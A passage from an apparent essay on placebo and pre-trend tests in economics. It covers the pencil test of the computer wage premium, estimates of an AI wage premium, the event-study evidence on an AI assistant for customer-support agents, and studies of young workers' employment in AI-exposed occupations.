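| Sitting down | 0.058 | 0.050 | no estimate | 0.065 |

In 1979 the wage premium for using a pencil was almost as large as the premium for using a computer. By 1991/92 the pencil premium had fallen to 3.5%, still more than four standard errors from zero. It probably exists because people who write, telephone and sit at work tend to have office jobs and abilities that pay better anyway, which data on education and experience don't fully capture, since nobody thinks employers were paying for skill with a pencil. Computer users tend to be the same people, so some of their premium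 must have the same origin.

It is harder to say how much of the computer premium is spurious. Adding the other tools to the regression cut the premium by about 40% in 1979 and about a quarter in 1991/92, but those tools are only rough proxies for whatever the surveys failed to record. The computer premium was also larger than the pencil premium in every survey, and by 1991/92 it was more than three times as large. The pencil results therefore discredited $\alpha$ as a measure of a computer's effect on pay, but they did not show that the true effect is zero. Spitz-Oener complains that economists mostly took the result as proof that the premium was spurious, and that research on the question largely stopped.

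*Computers and the Wage Structure* gives a separate reason to think that the estimates were too high. Krueger's premium was about as large as the return to two years of schooling, and it seems unlikely that the average user needed nearly that much training.

### Is a pencil a good placebo?

The pencil largely satisfies the first condition for a negative control, that it have no effect of its own on pay. A clerk in 1979 would have got little done without a pencil, but almost anyone can use one and any employer can afford one, so there is no reason to pay more to a worker who has one. Writing well may raise pay, but that is an ability of the worker, which is the sort of thing the test is supposed to detect. Sitting down at work is probably an even safer choice of control.

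It is more doubtful that the pencil premium has the same bias as the computer premium. Pencils and computers both went to people in office jobs, but computers were expensive, so employers had to decide who got them. Krueger thought that companies would start with the workers whose productivity they expected to rise most, whereas nobody rationed pencils that way. If the workers who got computers first were already better paid than other office workers, the computer premium contains a bias that the pencil premium lacks, and subtracting the pencil premium would leave some of that bias in.

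The test also can't detect effects that computers have on everybody's pay. Spitz-Oener cites an argument by the economist Kevin Lang that computers can change the wage structure by making other skills more valuable, even if workers earn nothing extra for using one. A manager might earn more because her staff have computers, whether or not she uses one herself.

### When the pencil premium disappeared

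Spitz-Oener repeated the analysis with the 1998/99 wave of the same German survey. The pencil premium had disappeared (0.003, with a standard error of 0.011), while the computer premium had grown to 0.146.

She then added controls one group at a time. Without controls, pencil users earned 5.7% more than non-users, but the difference was no longer significant once she accounted for personal characteristics and the tasks people did at work. The same controls reduced the computer premium from 0.275 to 0.123, and adding controls for 77 occupations reduced it to 0.076, but it remained clearly above zero.

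Her explanation, which she calls speculative, is that computers and pencils had come to be used in different jobs. In 1979 computer users and pencil users were in much the same occupations, such as office worker, technician and sales clerk. By 1998/99 pencil users were more often mechanics, electricians, masons or nurses. Meanwhile, occupations that took up computers had moved towards analysing, planning, negotiating and advising, which paid better.

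If Spitz-Oener is right about the occupations, though, the pencil was no longer a good placebo. It worked in 1979 because the same kind of people used pencils and computers. By 1998/99, 92% of workers used a pencil, so the regression compared nearly everyone with an unusual 8%. She also reports a correlation of 0.007 between using a pencil and sitting down, against 0.350 between using a computer and sitting down. Pencil use was no longer a good sign of a desk job, so a test with that placebo would probably have passed even if the computer premium were badly biased.

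The other placebos failed. Sitting down still carried a premium of 0.065 in 1998/99, larger than in either earlier survey with an estimate, and the calculator premium was as high as in the 1980s. Telephone users now earned significantly less than other workers, though telephones presumably don't lower wages. Someone who used sitting down as the placebo, which seems the better choice for that year, would have reached the same conclusion as DiNardo and Pischke.

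The result of a placebo test applies to one comparison in one place and period, and it may no longer hold if different people start using the placebo. The 1998/99 result doesn't validate the estimates from earlier years, when similar people used pencils and computers, or show that computers caused the wage premium that remains. More than 70% of the original gap disappeared when Spitz-Oener controlled for things the survey recorded, and the remaining 8% premium could reflect things it didn't record. That figure could also be an underestimate if computers helped people get into better occupations.

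Following the same workers as they start using computers removes any fixed difference in ability from the comparison, but Spitz-Oener notes that such studies gave conflicting answers for Britain and France. If the reward for ability rises over time, able workers' pay grows faster with or without a computer. And if employers avoid cutting wages, people who stop using computers keep their pay, which makes the premium look too small.

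### Do AI users earn more?

Recent estimates of an AI wage premium vary widely. PwC's *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026) put it at 62%, from an analysis of more than a billion job advertisements. *Pay and Beyond* (2025) found a premium of almost 30% in American advertisements by the end of 2025, after adjusting for industry, education, required experience, state and date. The advertisements asking for AI skills were also more likely to offer parental leave and remote work. These benefits may be part of the reward for AI skills, or employers who want AI skills may treat all their staff better.

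In *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, Koll, Li and Tavares (2026) made a much tighter comparison. They used 53 million American job advertisements to study skills, related to AI or not, that employers rarely requested in 2010–11 but commonly requested later. Within the same occupation, industry, firm, county and year, advertisements that listed a new skill offered 2 to 4% higher pay. New skills may really be worth more, so this is not a placebo test, and the figure isn't specific to AI. But it suggests that a large part of the bigger premiums comes from which firms and occupations ask for AI skills.

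Job advertisements also mix people who build AI systems with people who use them. *Are Artificial Intelligence (AI) Skills a Reward or a Gamble?* (Pouliakas, Santangelo and Dupire, 2025) looks at builders, using a 2021 survey of workers in 29 European countries to compare programmers who write AI code with programmers who don't. It finds a significant wage premium for writing AI code, much of which the workers' recorded characteristics could not explain. Other programmers are a far better comparison group than the whole workforce, but they are not a placebo, because programming itself pays. The survey also predates ChatGPT.

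Wage comparisons between ordinary AI users and non-users are likely to have the same problem as those for computers, because the two groups may differ in other ways that affect pay. Büchel and Monsef (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that pay and AI use were positively correlated at every level of education. In a survey of nearly 10,000 German employees, Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, found that 64% used AI tools and that use was much more common among skilled workers. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, compared changes in earnings over time and ruled out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. If the pay gap between Danish users and non-users is much larger than that, the rest is probably due to other differences between the two groups.

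Claims about productivity have a similar weakness. Morikawa (2026), in *Productivity Dynamics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, asked workers in Japan's machinery industry what share of their tasks they did with AI and how much more efficient it made them, and multiplied the two. People who had used AI in both 2024 and 2025 reported gains worth 6.0% of their overall productivity, while those who had started in the past year reported 1.9%. The continuing users had already reported 5.3% a year earlier, when people who later gave up AI reported only 1.7%. Morikawa attributes the pattern to both learning and selection, with the people whose work suits AI best adopting it first. The small rise from 5.3% to 6.0% suggests that selection accounts for much of the gap between continuing and new users, unless the continuing users did most of their learning before the first survey.

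### A pencil test for AI

None of these studies repeats its analysis with an ordinary office tool in place of AI, and there seems to be no published pencil test for users of generative AI. Such a test would not be hard to run with a survey that records pay, occupation, AI use and the use of other tools. Pouliakas and colleagues used a survey that covered email and word processing as well as AI programming, so a version of the test for AI developers may already be possible.

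Germany is again a promising place to study users. *Digital Transformation and the Changing World of Work (DiWaBe 2.0)* (2025) describes a 2024 survey of about 9,800 employees that covers AI and other workplace technologies. Hall's *IT skills* uses another 2024 survey, run partly by the vocational training institute that helped run the pencil surveys.

A good placebo tool is hard to find. Email is a poor placebo because nearly every office worker uses it, as with the pencil in 1998/99. Spreadsheets are also poor, because skill with them may well raise pay. A second monitor might work, since employers give them to roughly the same people who get AI licences, and using one takes no skill that would raise pay. But Arntz and colleagues find that many employees take up AI on their own initiative, and a monitor would not capture whatever distinguishes those employees. For them, a closer match is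 using AI only for private purposes, the modern equivalent of Krueger's home computer. It has the same drawback, that some private use is really for work.

The researcher would estimate the AI premium and the placebo premium separately and then together, comparing people within the same occupation. This comparison should be feasible because *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* finds that in most American occupations fewer than half of workers use generative AI.

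A survey would need 9,800 people to have about an 80% chance of detecting a placebo premium of 3%, which is roughly the size of the pencil premium in 1985/86 and 1991/92. This estimate is based on the standard errors in the 1998/99 German data.

Records of what the same people earned before November 2022 would make the test much more informative. If AI users were already better paid then but people with second monitors were not, the monitor would be a poor placebo.

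## An AI assistant for customer-support agents: what flat earlier trends show

In *Generative AI at Work*, one of the best-known studies of AI at work, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company gave some of them an AI assistant. They estimated that the assistant raised output by 15% on average. They also had records of the same agents' earlier performance, so they could check whether those who got the assistant were already improving faster than the others. Economists call such a difference a pre-trend, and testing for one has become routine in difference-in-differences studies.

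### The rollout and the estimated gain

The company sells business software, and its agents answer technical questions from small American businesses by chat. Most of the agents work in the Philippines. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggests replies and documentation links during the chat, and the agent decides whether to use them.

After a small randomised pilot in August 2020, the company introduced the assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Agents first had to attend a three-hour online training session. Only two trainers ran these sessions, so access spread gradually. Managers chose when each agent attended and tried not to send a whole team at once. In the average team, 5% of agents had access in October 2020 and 70% in January 2021. The assistant went to 1,636 agents, while more than 3,500 never got it.

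The main outcome is the number of chats an agent successfully resolves per hour. Agents who later got the assistant were already resolving 2.0 per hour, against 1.7 for those who never got it, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be biased. With controls only for month and location, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.47 chats per hour. Comparing each agent with their own earlier record reduced the estimate to 0.37. Also adjusting for growing experience reduced it to 0.30, or 15% of these agents' earlier rate. Agents who never had the assistant also improved with experience, from about 1.8 chats per hour to about 2.5 in eight to ten months.

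Agents who got access in their first month on the job gained the most, resolving 0.71 more chats per hour. The gain for agents with over a year of experience was 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### The event-study equation

An ordinary difference-in-differences estimate gives one number for the whole period after access. An event study gives a separate estimate for each month before and after it. For the support agents, the equation is

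$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \gamma X_{it} + \sum_{j \neq -1} \tau_j D^{\,j}_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

- $Y_{it}$ is the number of chats that agent $i$ resolves per hour in month $t$.
- $\alpha_i$ is the agent's own constant level, which removes permanent differences in skill.
- $\lambda_t$ is whatever month $t$ did to everyone's output, such as a busy tax season.
- $\gamma X_{it}$ is the effect of the agent's experience.
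- $D^{\,j}_{it}$ is 1 if month $t$ comes $j$ months after the agent's first month with the assistant, and 0 otherwise. For someone who got access in December 2020, $D^{-3}$ is 1 in September 2020 and $D^{2}$ is 1 in February 2021. For someone who never got access, it is always 0.
- $\tau_j$ is the quantity of interest, the gap between agents $j$ months from access and comparable agents without it.
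- $\varepsilon_{it}$ is everything else.

The sum leaves out $j = -1$, the month before access. *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* (Abadie, Angrist and colleagues, 2025) explains that all the $D$ terms together add up to 1 for anyone who is ever treated, so a regression cannot separate them from that person's constant level. Setting $\tau_{-1}$ to zero solves the problem, and every other $\tau_j$ then measures a change relative to that month. Because some agents never got the assistant, the researchers did not have to fix a second coefficient. If every agent had eventually got it, they would have had to do so, and they could not have detected a steady drift.

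The coefficients for $j \geq 0$ estimate the assistant's effect. Those for $j \leq -2$ should be zero unless agents acted in anticipation of the assistant, so they provide a falsification test.

The most common is to check each coefficient separately and call the test passed if none is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. With nine independent coefficients, though, a sound design would fail this test 37% of the time. A joint test avoids the problem by combining them into one statistic,

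$$W = \hat\tau_{pre}'\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,\hat\tau_{pre}$$

where $\hat\tau_{pre}$ is the list of early coefficients and $\hat\Sigma$ holds their variances and covariances. If all the true values are zero, $W$ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are coefficients. A researcher who is mainly worried about a steady drift can instead fit a line through the early coefficients and test its slope.

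Ordinary regression can give wrong estimates when agents get the assistant at different times, because it partly compares agents who get it later with those who already have it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used Sun and Abraham's method, which estimates the coefficients separately for each group of agents who started together and then averages them.

### The months before access

The event-study graph runs from ten months before access to five months after. Output jumps in the first month with the assistant, rises slightly in the second and then stays level. *Generative AI at work* (2025), a set of teaching notes on the study, reports no pre-trend in the graph but adds that the company did not choose agents at random.

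Brynjolfsson and colleagues show these coefficients only in a graph, but they published the numbers for another outcome, the length of each chat. The table gives those estimates in minutes relative to the reference period, with standard errors in brackets. Both columns use the same chats from before agents had access to the assistant. The first column compares them with later chats held while the assistant was working, and the second with those held during outages.

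| Periods before access | Assistant working | During outages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 (0.55) | 2.09 (0.58) |
| 9 | 0.55 (0.53) | 2.13 (0.55) |
| 8 | −0.22 (0.48) | 1.41 (0.50) |
| 7 | −0.30 (0.47) | 1.27 (0.49) |
| 6 | 0.87 (0.46) | 2.20 (0.47) |
| 5 | 0.44 (0.39) | 1.44 (0.38) |
| 4 | 0.42 (0.34) | 1.05 (0.32) |
| 3 | 0.14 (0.31) | 0.34 (0.30) |
| 2 | −0.15 (0.25) | −0.21 (0.25) |
| First period with access | −4.11 (0.27) | −3.47 (3.71) |

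In the first column, no coefficient from before access is significant at the 5% level, and then chats suddenly become about four minutes shorter. These early coefficients provide a fairly powerful test for a steady drift. If chats had been getting 0.2 minutes shorter each period, the coefficient for ten periods before access would have been 1.8, and a test of that coefficient alone would have detected the drift about 90% of the time. Even so, a drift of that size would explain only 0.2 minutes of the 4.1-minute drop.

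The second column is less reassuring because seven of the nine early coefficients are significant, and they suggest that chats were already getting shorter by about 0.3 minutes per period. Both columns use the same chats from before access, so the difference presumably comes from the other terms in the regression, such as the effects of month and experience, which are estimated from fewer chats because the second column leaves out most of the later ones. Even this steeper drift would explain little of the sudden fall in the first column, but it matters more for what the outages were supposed to show.

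### Other checks on the estimate

The assistant sometimes broke down for minutes or hours, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these outages to test whether agents had learned from it. In the seventh and eighth periods with access, chats during outages were about 8 minutes shorter than before access, which they interpret as lasting learning. But the earlier drift, if it continued, would account for about 2 of those minutes. The estimates also vary widely between periods. In the sixth period, chats during outages were 0.8 minutes longer.

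The teaching notes call the outage analysis a falsification test. An assistant that is switched off can't suggest replies, so a gain during outages could be a sign of bias. The gain could also come from what agents have already learned, so outages are a poor placebo in later periods. Outages are a better placebo in the first period, when agents have had little time to learn, but the estimate is far too noisy. Even if the whole 4.1-minute effect were bias, a test with a standard error of 3.7 minutes would detect it only about 20% of the time.

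Regression to the mean could also make it look as if the assistant helps weak agents most, because an agent classed as weak after an unlucky few months will probably do better the next month anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided agents into three groups by their skill when they got access to the assistant, and plotted each group's raw output. Regression to the mean should have lowered the best agents' output and raised the weakest agents' output, but output rose in all three groups. This is only a rough check, since output also rises with experience, which could hide a fall among the best agents.

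In the pilot, the company chose about half of some 50 agents by lottery to get the assistant. This would have been the best check, but the researchers have no records of which agents were in the control group. They instead compared the 22 agents who got the assistant with all agents who had not yet got it, and found a gain of 0.20 chats per hour, with a standard error of 0.085. That is consistent with the main result, but the comparison is not randomised.

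To try to remove the effect of managers choosing stronger agents first, the study also used the date when anyone on an agent's team first got access to predict the agent's own access date. The estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55, so there is no sign that managers' choices within teams had inflated it.

### What a pre-trend test can miss

A flat pre-trend is reassuring only if the test would have detected a drift large enough to matter. Suppose the treated group is drifting upwards by 2 points per period relative to the control group, for reasons unrelated to the treatment. The researcher can test one early coefficient, which has a standard error of 2. Its true value is −2, because the treated group was 2 points lower one period before the reference period. That is one standard error from zero, so the test detects the drift about 17% of the time. If the drift continues, it adds 2 points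 to the estimated effect in the first period of treatment and 10 points by the fifth. Passing this test multiplies the odds that the design is sound by only 1.14, according to the Bayesian formula in the flu section.

Adding earlier periods makes a steady drift much easier to detect. Three periods before the reference period, the treated group was 6 points lower, and a test of that coefficient alone would detect the drift 85% of the time if the coefficient had the same standard error. But earlier periods don't help if the drift began recently, and an accelerating drift may be too small to detect before treatment and still cause a large bias afterwards.

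Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, investigated how serious this is in practice. He searched three leading economics journals for papers published between 2014 and June 2018 and found 70 with an event-study graph. Most did not have the data he needed, and after other exclusions he had 12. Five of the 12 discussed whether individual early coefficients were significant, and one reported a joint test. None said how large a pre-trend its data could rule out. (Three had at least one significant early coefficient and were published anyway.)

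For each paper, Roth calculated how steep a steady drift would have to be for the usual test to catch it 80% of the time, and how much bias that drift would cause. The bias was often about as large as the effect the paper had reported, and sometimes larger. With a drift that the test would catch half the time, the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time in the worst case.

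A second problem arises when researchers or journals keep only the studies that pass. The early and late coefficients are measured against the same reference month, so if output in that month happens to be unusually low, they all look higher. In the example, the early coefficient would be −2 without noise. A study is more likely to pass if noise has raised that coefficient towards zero, but in that case noise has probably raised the estimated effect too. If the noise is equally large and independent in every period, the average bias in the first period of treatment is 2.0 points across all studies and about 2.3 among those that pass.

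In Roth's simulations of the published papers, this extra bias was as much as 103% of the original bias for the effect in the first period, and as much as 48% for the average effect. It usually increased the total bias. Rejecting studies that fail the test can still be worthwhile, because it keeps out some badly biased ones, and Roth shows that the net effect can be helpful or harmful. He also notes that his sample contains only published papers, so it might over-represent studies with weak tests.

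Some designs produce both a flat pre-trend and a false effect, such as dating scientists' use of language models from their first flagged paper. Renault and colleagues worked out what happens under this rule if the detector flags a share $p$ of papers at random and AI has no effect. A researcher who averages $\mu$ papers a month will average only $\mu(1-p)$ in the months between ChatGPT's launch and the first flag. The reduction is the same in each of those months, so the trend is flat. Afterwards output returns to $\mu$, and the event study shows a lasting rise of $-\ln(1-p)$ on the logarithmic scale, or 0.36 if $p$ is 0.3. In their simulation, a conventional test found a significant positive effect 99.8% of the time, compared with 4.9% when they assigned the dates at random.

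### Bounding the bias

Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed an alternative in 2023. Instead of asking whether the earlier trends were exactly parallel, the researcher assumes that any later departure from parallel trends is at most some multiple of the worst earlier one. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the groups in period $t$ that the treatment did not cause. The assumption is that, for every period from the treatment onwards,

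$$|\delta_t - \delta_{t-1}| \leq \bar M \times \max_{s<0}|\delta_s - \delta_{s-1}|$$

With $\bar M = 1$, the gap can change by as much per period after treatment as it ever did before. The researcher calculates a confidence interval for various values of $\bar M$ and reports the smallest value at which the interval includes zero. Readers can then decide whether a violation that large is plausible.

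In a rough calculation that ignores sampling error, the immediate effect on chat length is much more secure than the later ones. While the assistant was working, the largest change between neighbouring early coefficients was 1.18 minutes, from −0.30 to 0.87. Chats in the first period with access were 4.11 minutes shorter, so the effect disappears only if $\bar M$ reaches about 3.5. By the fifth period, five such changes could have accumulated in the same direction, but the estimated effect was still only 4.2 minutes, so it disappears at an $\bar M$ of about 0.7.

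A proper calculation would account for sampling error, because the jump of 1.18 minutes may be mostly noise. In a small study, noisy early coefficients make the bounds very wide, but they make an ordinary pre-trend test easier to pass.

### Arguments for keeping the test

Some researchers have responded to these criticisms by defending pre-trend tests. Abadie and colleagues think checking for pre-trends is usually, but not always, a good idea. Mikhaeil and Harshaw (*In Defense of the Pre-Test*, 2026) accept the statistical criticisms but worry that researchers will conclude they should stop testing. They argue that if two groups were moving very differently before the treatment, there is little reason to think the earlier data are informative about the bias afterwards. Bounds based on the earlier violations would then be unjustified too.

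They propose that the researcher choose an acceptable level of violation in advance. If the earlier violations are below that level, the researcher assumes the later ones are no worse and widens the confidence interval to allow for them. Otherwise, the researcher reports no estimate. The intervals remain valid among studies that pass, which deals with the extra bias Roth found.

Mikhaeil and Harshaw illustrate this with a reform in Vietnam that abolished elected councils in some districts. Before the reform, treated and untreated places had moved almost in parallel on cultural and educational programmes and fairly closely on access to tap water. Mikhaeil and Harshaw therefore calculated intervals for both outcomes, and each included zero. They gave no estimate for agricultural advice centres because the earlier trends were too different.

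The acceptable level has the same advantage as the range in an equivalence test, but it is just as hard to choose. Like parallel trends, the assumption that later violations are no worse than earlier ones cannot be tested. The method also covers only treatments that start for everyone at once, so it would need adapting for the support agents.

### Thousands of false events

Researchers can also use placebo dates to find out how much an estimate varies when nothing has happened. Coglianese and Fang (2026), at the US Federal Reserve, did this in *An Evaluation of Difference-in-Differences Methods Using Placebo Event Studies*. They picked a state and a month at random, such as Nebraska in October 1998, and estimated the "effect" of a non-existent event on outcomes such as unemployment, employment and house prices. They ran more than 134,000 of these event studies with 13 estimation methods.

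The placebo estimates should average zero because the dates are random. Their spread shows how large an estimate chance can produce, without relying on the assumptions behind a conventional standard error. If far more than 5% of the false events appear significant, as in Fowler and Hall's check on the shark-attack study, the conventional standard errors are too small.

No method was best for every outcome. More flexible methods, which build a comparison group by matching the treated state's past, sometimes did much better than ordinary regression and sometimes much worse. The choice of state for the placebo event mattered at least as much as the method. Estimates for large, diverse states such as Texas and Ohio varied less than those for Nevada, Alaska or Hawaii, probably because Texas is easier to match with a mix of other states than Alaska is. Coglianese and Fang conclude that researchers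 should run placebo events in their own data instead of relying on a method's general reputation.

Testing random dates can reveal that standard errors are too small, but not that the way the real dates were chosen biased the result. A researcher could assign random false access dates to the 3,500 agents who never had the assistant and see how often a gain of 0.30 appears. If it almost never did, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the real gain, but managers might still have chosen the real dates in a way that favoured the assistant.

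### How reassuring the support agents' trends are

The flat earlier trends make it very unlikely that a steady drift explains the whole gain. If output had drifted up by 0.30 chats per hour every month, then nine months before the reference month it would have been 2.7 chats per hour lower, which is impossible because these agents averaged only 2.0. A drift would also have kept raising the estimate after agents got access, but the actual gain appeared almost at once and then levelled off.

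Flat earlier trends can't rule out the effect of something else that changed when agents got access. The rollout helps more with this than the test does, because people on the same team started in different months, so a new manager or an easier product would have affected agents with and without the assistant alike. Studies of ChatGPT's launch lack this advantage, including those of young workers in AI-exposed jobs, where the decline may have begun before the launch. The company also assigned chats by availability, so agents with the assistant should not have got easier ones. The remaining alternative explanations are tied to an individual agent's start date, such as a manager choosing people who were about to improve, or a benefit from the training session itself.

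The size of the gain is less certain than its existence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used five methods, which gave estimates from 0.22 to 0.58 chats per hour, or about 11% to 29%. Sampling error is a smaller problem, since the 0.30 estimate is six standard errors from zero even with the most cautious of their three standard-error calculations.

Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale. If everyone's output had risen by 20% without the assistant, agents who started at 2.0 chats per hour would have gained 0.40 and those who started at 1.7 would have gained 0.34. The difference of 0.06 would be a fifth of the estimated effect. Abadie and colleagues stress that trends that are parallel in percentage terms generally aren't parallel in absolute terms.

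A separate field experiment at Alibaba supports the direction of the effect. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that customer-service agents with an AI assistant responded faster, even later in the chat, when the assistant was no longer active.

The flat trends provide the least support for the study's most striking finding, that novices gain most. An agent with ten months of records before access has been in the job for about ten months, and agents with more than a year of experience gained almost nothing. An agent who got access in their first month has practically no earlier trend to test, and about 300 of the 1,636 agents with the assistant have no records from before access. The closest test for newer agents comes from a group who got the assistant in their fifth month. For their first four months they improved at the same rate as agents who never got it, and then they improved faster.

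## Young workers in AI-exposed jobs: a decline that may have begun before ChatGPT

The best-known study of how jobs have changed since ChatGPT's launch compares occupations, because ChatGPT, unlike the support agents' assistant, was not rolled out gradually. Employment trends in those occupations were already diverging before the launch.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that young people's employment in AI-exposed American jobs was 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with other jobs. (Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the study of support agents.) Other researchers have since tested the result by checking earlier dates, other age groups and other countries' records.

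### What the payroll records show

The records come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gives them 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. For earlier trends, they use a second sample of firms present since January 2018. They rank occupations by a published score of AI exposure and divide them into five groups (quintiles).

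Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two quintiles of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had also grown by 10%, they would have ended with 110 young workers for every 100 at the start instead of 89, a shortfall of about 19%. Workers aged 35 to 49 had no such shortfall, and their employment in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10%. The gap among young workers came from less hiring, since departures from exposed jobs did not rise.

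The headline figure was 13% in August 2025, 16% in the November version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) and later 19%, but the last figure is not comparable with the first two. The first two come from a regression that compares quintiles within the same firm, which removes anything that affects the whole firm equally. The 19% comes from the simple comparison above, which already showed a 15% shortfall in July 2025.

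The within-firm estimate has weakened since the first version. Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the matching of job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations. With the original sample rules, the estimate for the most exposed quintile is now less than half its former size and no longer significant, although it is significant with looser rules. The estimate for the second most exposed quintile has held up.

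In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) present these findings as descriptive and say they do not estimate a causal effect. On whether AI is responsible, they write, "We cannot yet answer that question definitively." They do give reasons to think AI plays a meaningful role, and the tests below bear on those reasons.

### Exposed jobs were already losing ground

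In the sample that goes back to 2018, employment in the most and least exposed quintiles did not follow parallel trends. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, probably because the pandemic did less damage to office work. It has since fallen by about 30 points.

One explanation is that exposed jobs were only losing what they had gained in a pandemic boom. If so, the decline should have stopped when they returned to their 2018–2019 level, which they did by November 2022. Instead it continued for more than three years, and about 17 of the 30 points lie below that level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use this to argue against a temporary disturbance, and the argument is good if 2018–2019 was a normal level.

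The argument is much weaker against a lasting trend. Exposed jobs lost 13 points in about 29 months before ChatGPT, or 0.45 points a month, and 17 points in the 43 months after it, or 0.40 points a month. The decline was therefore no faster after the launch, and a steady drift that began in mid-2020 could account for all of it. For AI to have caused the later decline, the earlier one must have been a rebound that was about to end by itself, and AI's effect must have begun at roughly the same time. This is possible, but the trend gives no evidence of such a change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list disrupted schooling and remote work alongside AI as lasting changes that might have hurt young workers in particular.

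### Spring 2022 and early 2020 as placebo dates

Iscenko and Curto Millet used 238 million American job advertisements to look for the start of the downturn. Vacancies in the most exposed quintile peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. Anyone who had dated the arrival of AI to April 2022 would therefore also have found an apparent effect.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York got a similar result with a different exposure score, which includes data on what people use AI for. Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) is an event study of job postings around ChatGPT's launch. Postings for exposed occupations began to fall behind before 2022, there was no clear further break after the launch, and the gap stopped growing after 2023.

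AI was probably not yet affecting hiring much in spring 2022. GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, became publicly available that June, and Frank and colleagues point out that Copilot cannot explain why clerical, legal and engineering occupations weakened around the same time. The company in the support-agent study had an AI assistant as early as 2020, but few others did.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also doubt that AI could have caused the decline so soon after ChatGPT's launch. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not sell a business version of ChatGPT until that August, and late in the year fewer than 10% of large American businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

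Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, partly accept this. In their within-firm regression the decline becomes notable only in 2024, and they think other factors probably caused at least some of the earlier fall. A 2024 start makes an AI effect more plausible, because more companies were using the tools by then. But the within-firm regression is the part of the study that revisions have weakened most.

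Iscenko and Curto Millet's other placebo date, the hiring slump of early 2020, is less convincing. Vacancies fell more in exposed occupations, which suggests that these occupations suffer more in any downturn, but payroll records for 2020 show that hiring fell less in exposed jobs and departures fell more. Unemployment claims also show exposed workers doing relatively well. A fall in vacancies for exposed jobs therefore need not lead to a fall in employment, and the 2020 result does not establish that an ordinary downturn would produce the gap in the payroll data.

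Frank and colleagues based their own timing test on those unemployment claims, which cover January 2015 to October 2025. The share of workers in exposed occupations claiming benefits began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's launch. But early 2022 was an unusually good time for these workers, and the later level is close to the one before the pandemic, so the rise may have been a return to normal. Adjusting for interest rates removes the apparent effect of the launch, but this result is hard to interpret because rates and AI use rose in nearly the same period, and a single national cycle provides little information for separating their effects.

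Unemployment claims also measure job loss, but the payroll decline came from reduced hiring. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) traces the decline mainly to fewer people moving straight from outside the workforce into a job. Graduates who find no work often cannot claim benefits, so the claims data could miss most of what happened to new graduates.

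For this reason Frank and colleagues also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 took highly exposed jobs at lower rates than the classes of 2013 to 2020 had at the same stage, and the shortfall began months before ChatGPT's release. As a placebo test, they repeated the comparison for the tenth of jobs with the least exposure and found no significant shortfall. But when they sorted jobs by salary instead, recent graduates also took better-paid jobs at lower rates, so the shortfall seems to have been broader than AI exposure. The least exposed jobs were a poor placebo for isolating the effect of AI exposure, because a general slump in graduate hiring would hardly affect them either.

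### A rate rise seven months before ChatGPT

Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's launch. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, used this interval to separate the two events in 4.6 million job advertisements:

$$\ln(\text{postings}_{it}) = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta_1\,\text{Rate}_t\,\text{High}_i + \beta_2\,\text{GPT}_t\,\text{High}_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

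Here $\alpha_i$ is occupation $i$'s usual level of advertising, and $\gamma_t$ is whatever affected all occupations equally in month $t$. $\text{High}_i$ is 1 for the most exposed quarter of occupations. $\text{Rate}_t$ is 1 from April 2022, and $\text{GPT}_t$ is 1 from December 2022. The coefficient $\beta_1$ measures how far exposed occupations fell behind after the rate rise, and $\beta_2$ measures any further change after ChatGPT.

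The table gives results for two exposure scores, with standard errors in brackets. The payroll study uses the American score.

| | After the rate rise ($\beta_1$) | Further change after ChatGPT ($\beta_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish exposure score | −0.127 (0.039) | −0.062 (0.038) |
| American exposure score | −0.022 (0.043) | −0.096 (0.043) |
| Swedish score, with a separate trend for exposed occupations | −0.068 (0.050) | 0.018 (0.040) |
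| American score, with a separate trend for exposed occupations | 0.029 (0.057) | −0.028 (0.049) |

With the Swedish score, exposed occupations lost about 12% of their advertisements relative to others after the rate rise. The further loss after ChatGPT is not significant, although the confidence interval for $\beta_2$ includes losses of up to 13%. Lodefalk and colleagues conclude that the fall in advertising fits higher interest rates better than AI. With the American score, however, almost all of the relative fall comes after ChatGPT. The two scores put 85% of occupations in the same quarter, so the result depends on how the other 15% are classified. When the model gives exposed occupations their own trend, the estimated change is not significant at either date.

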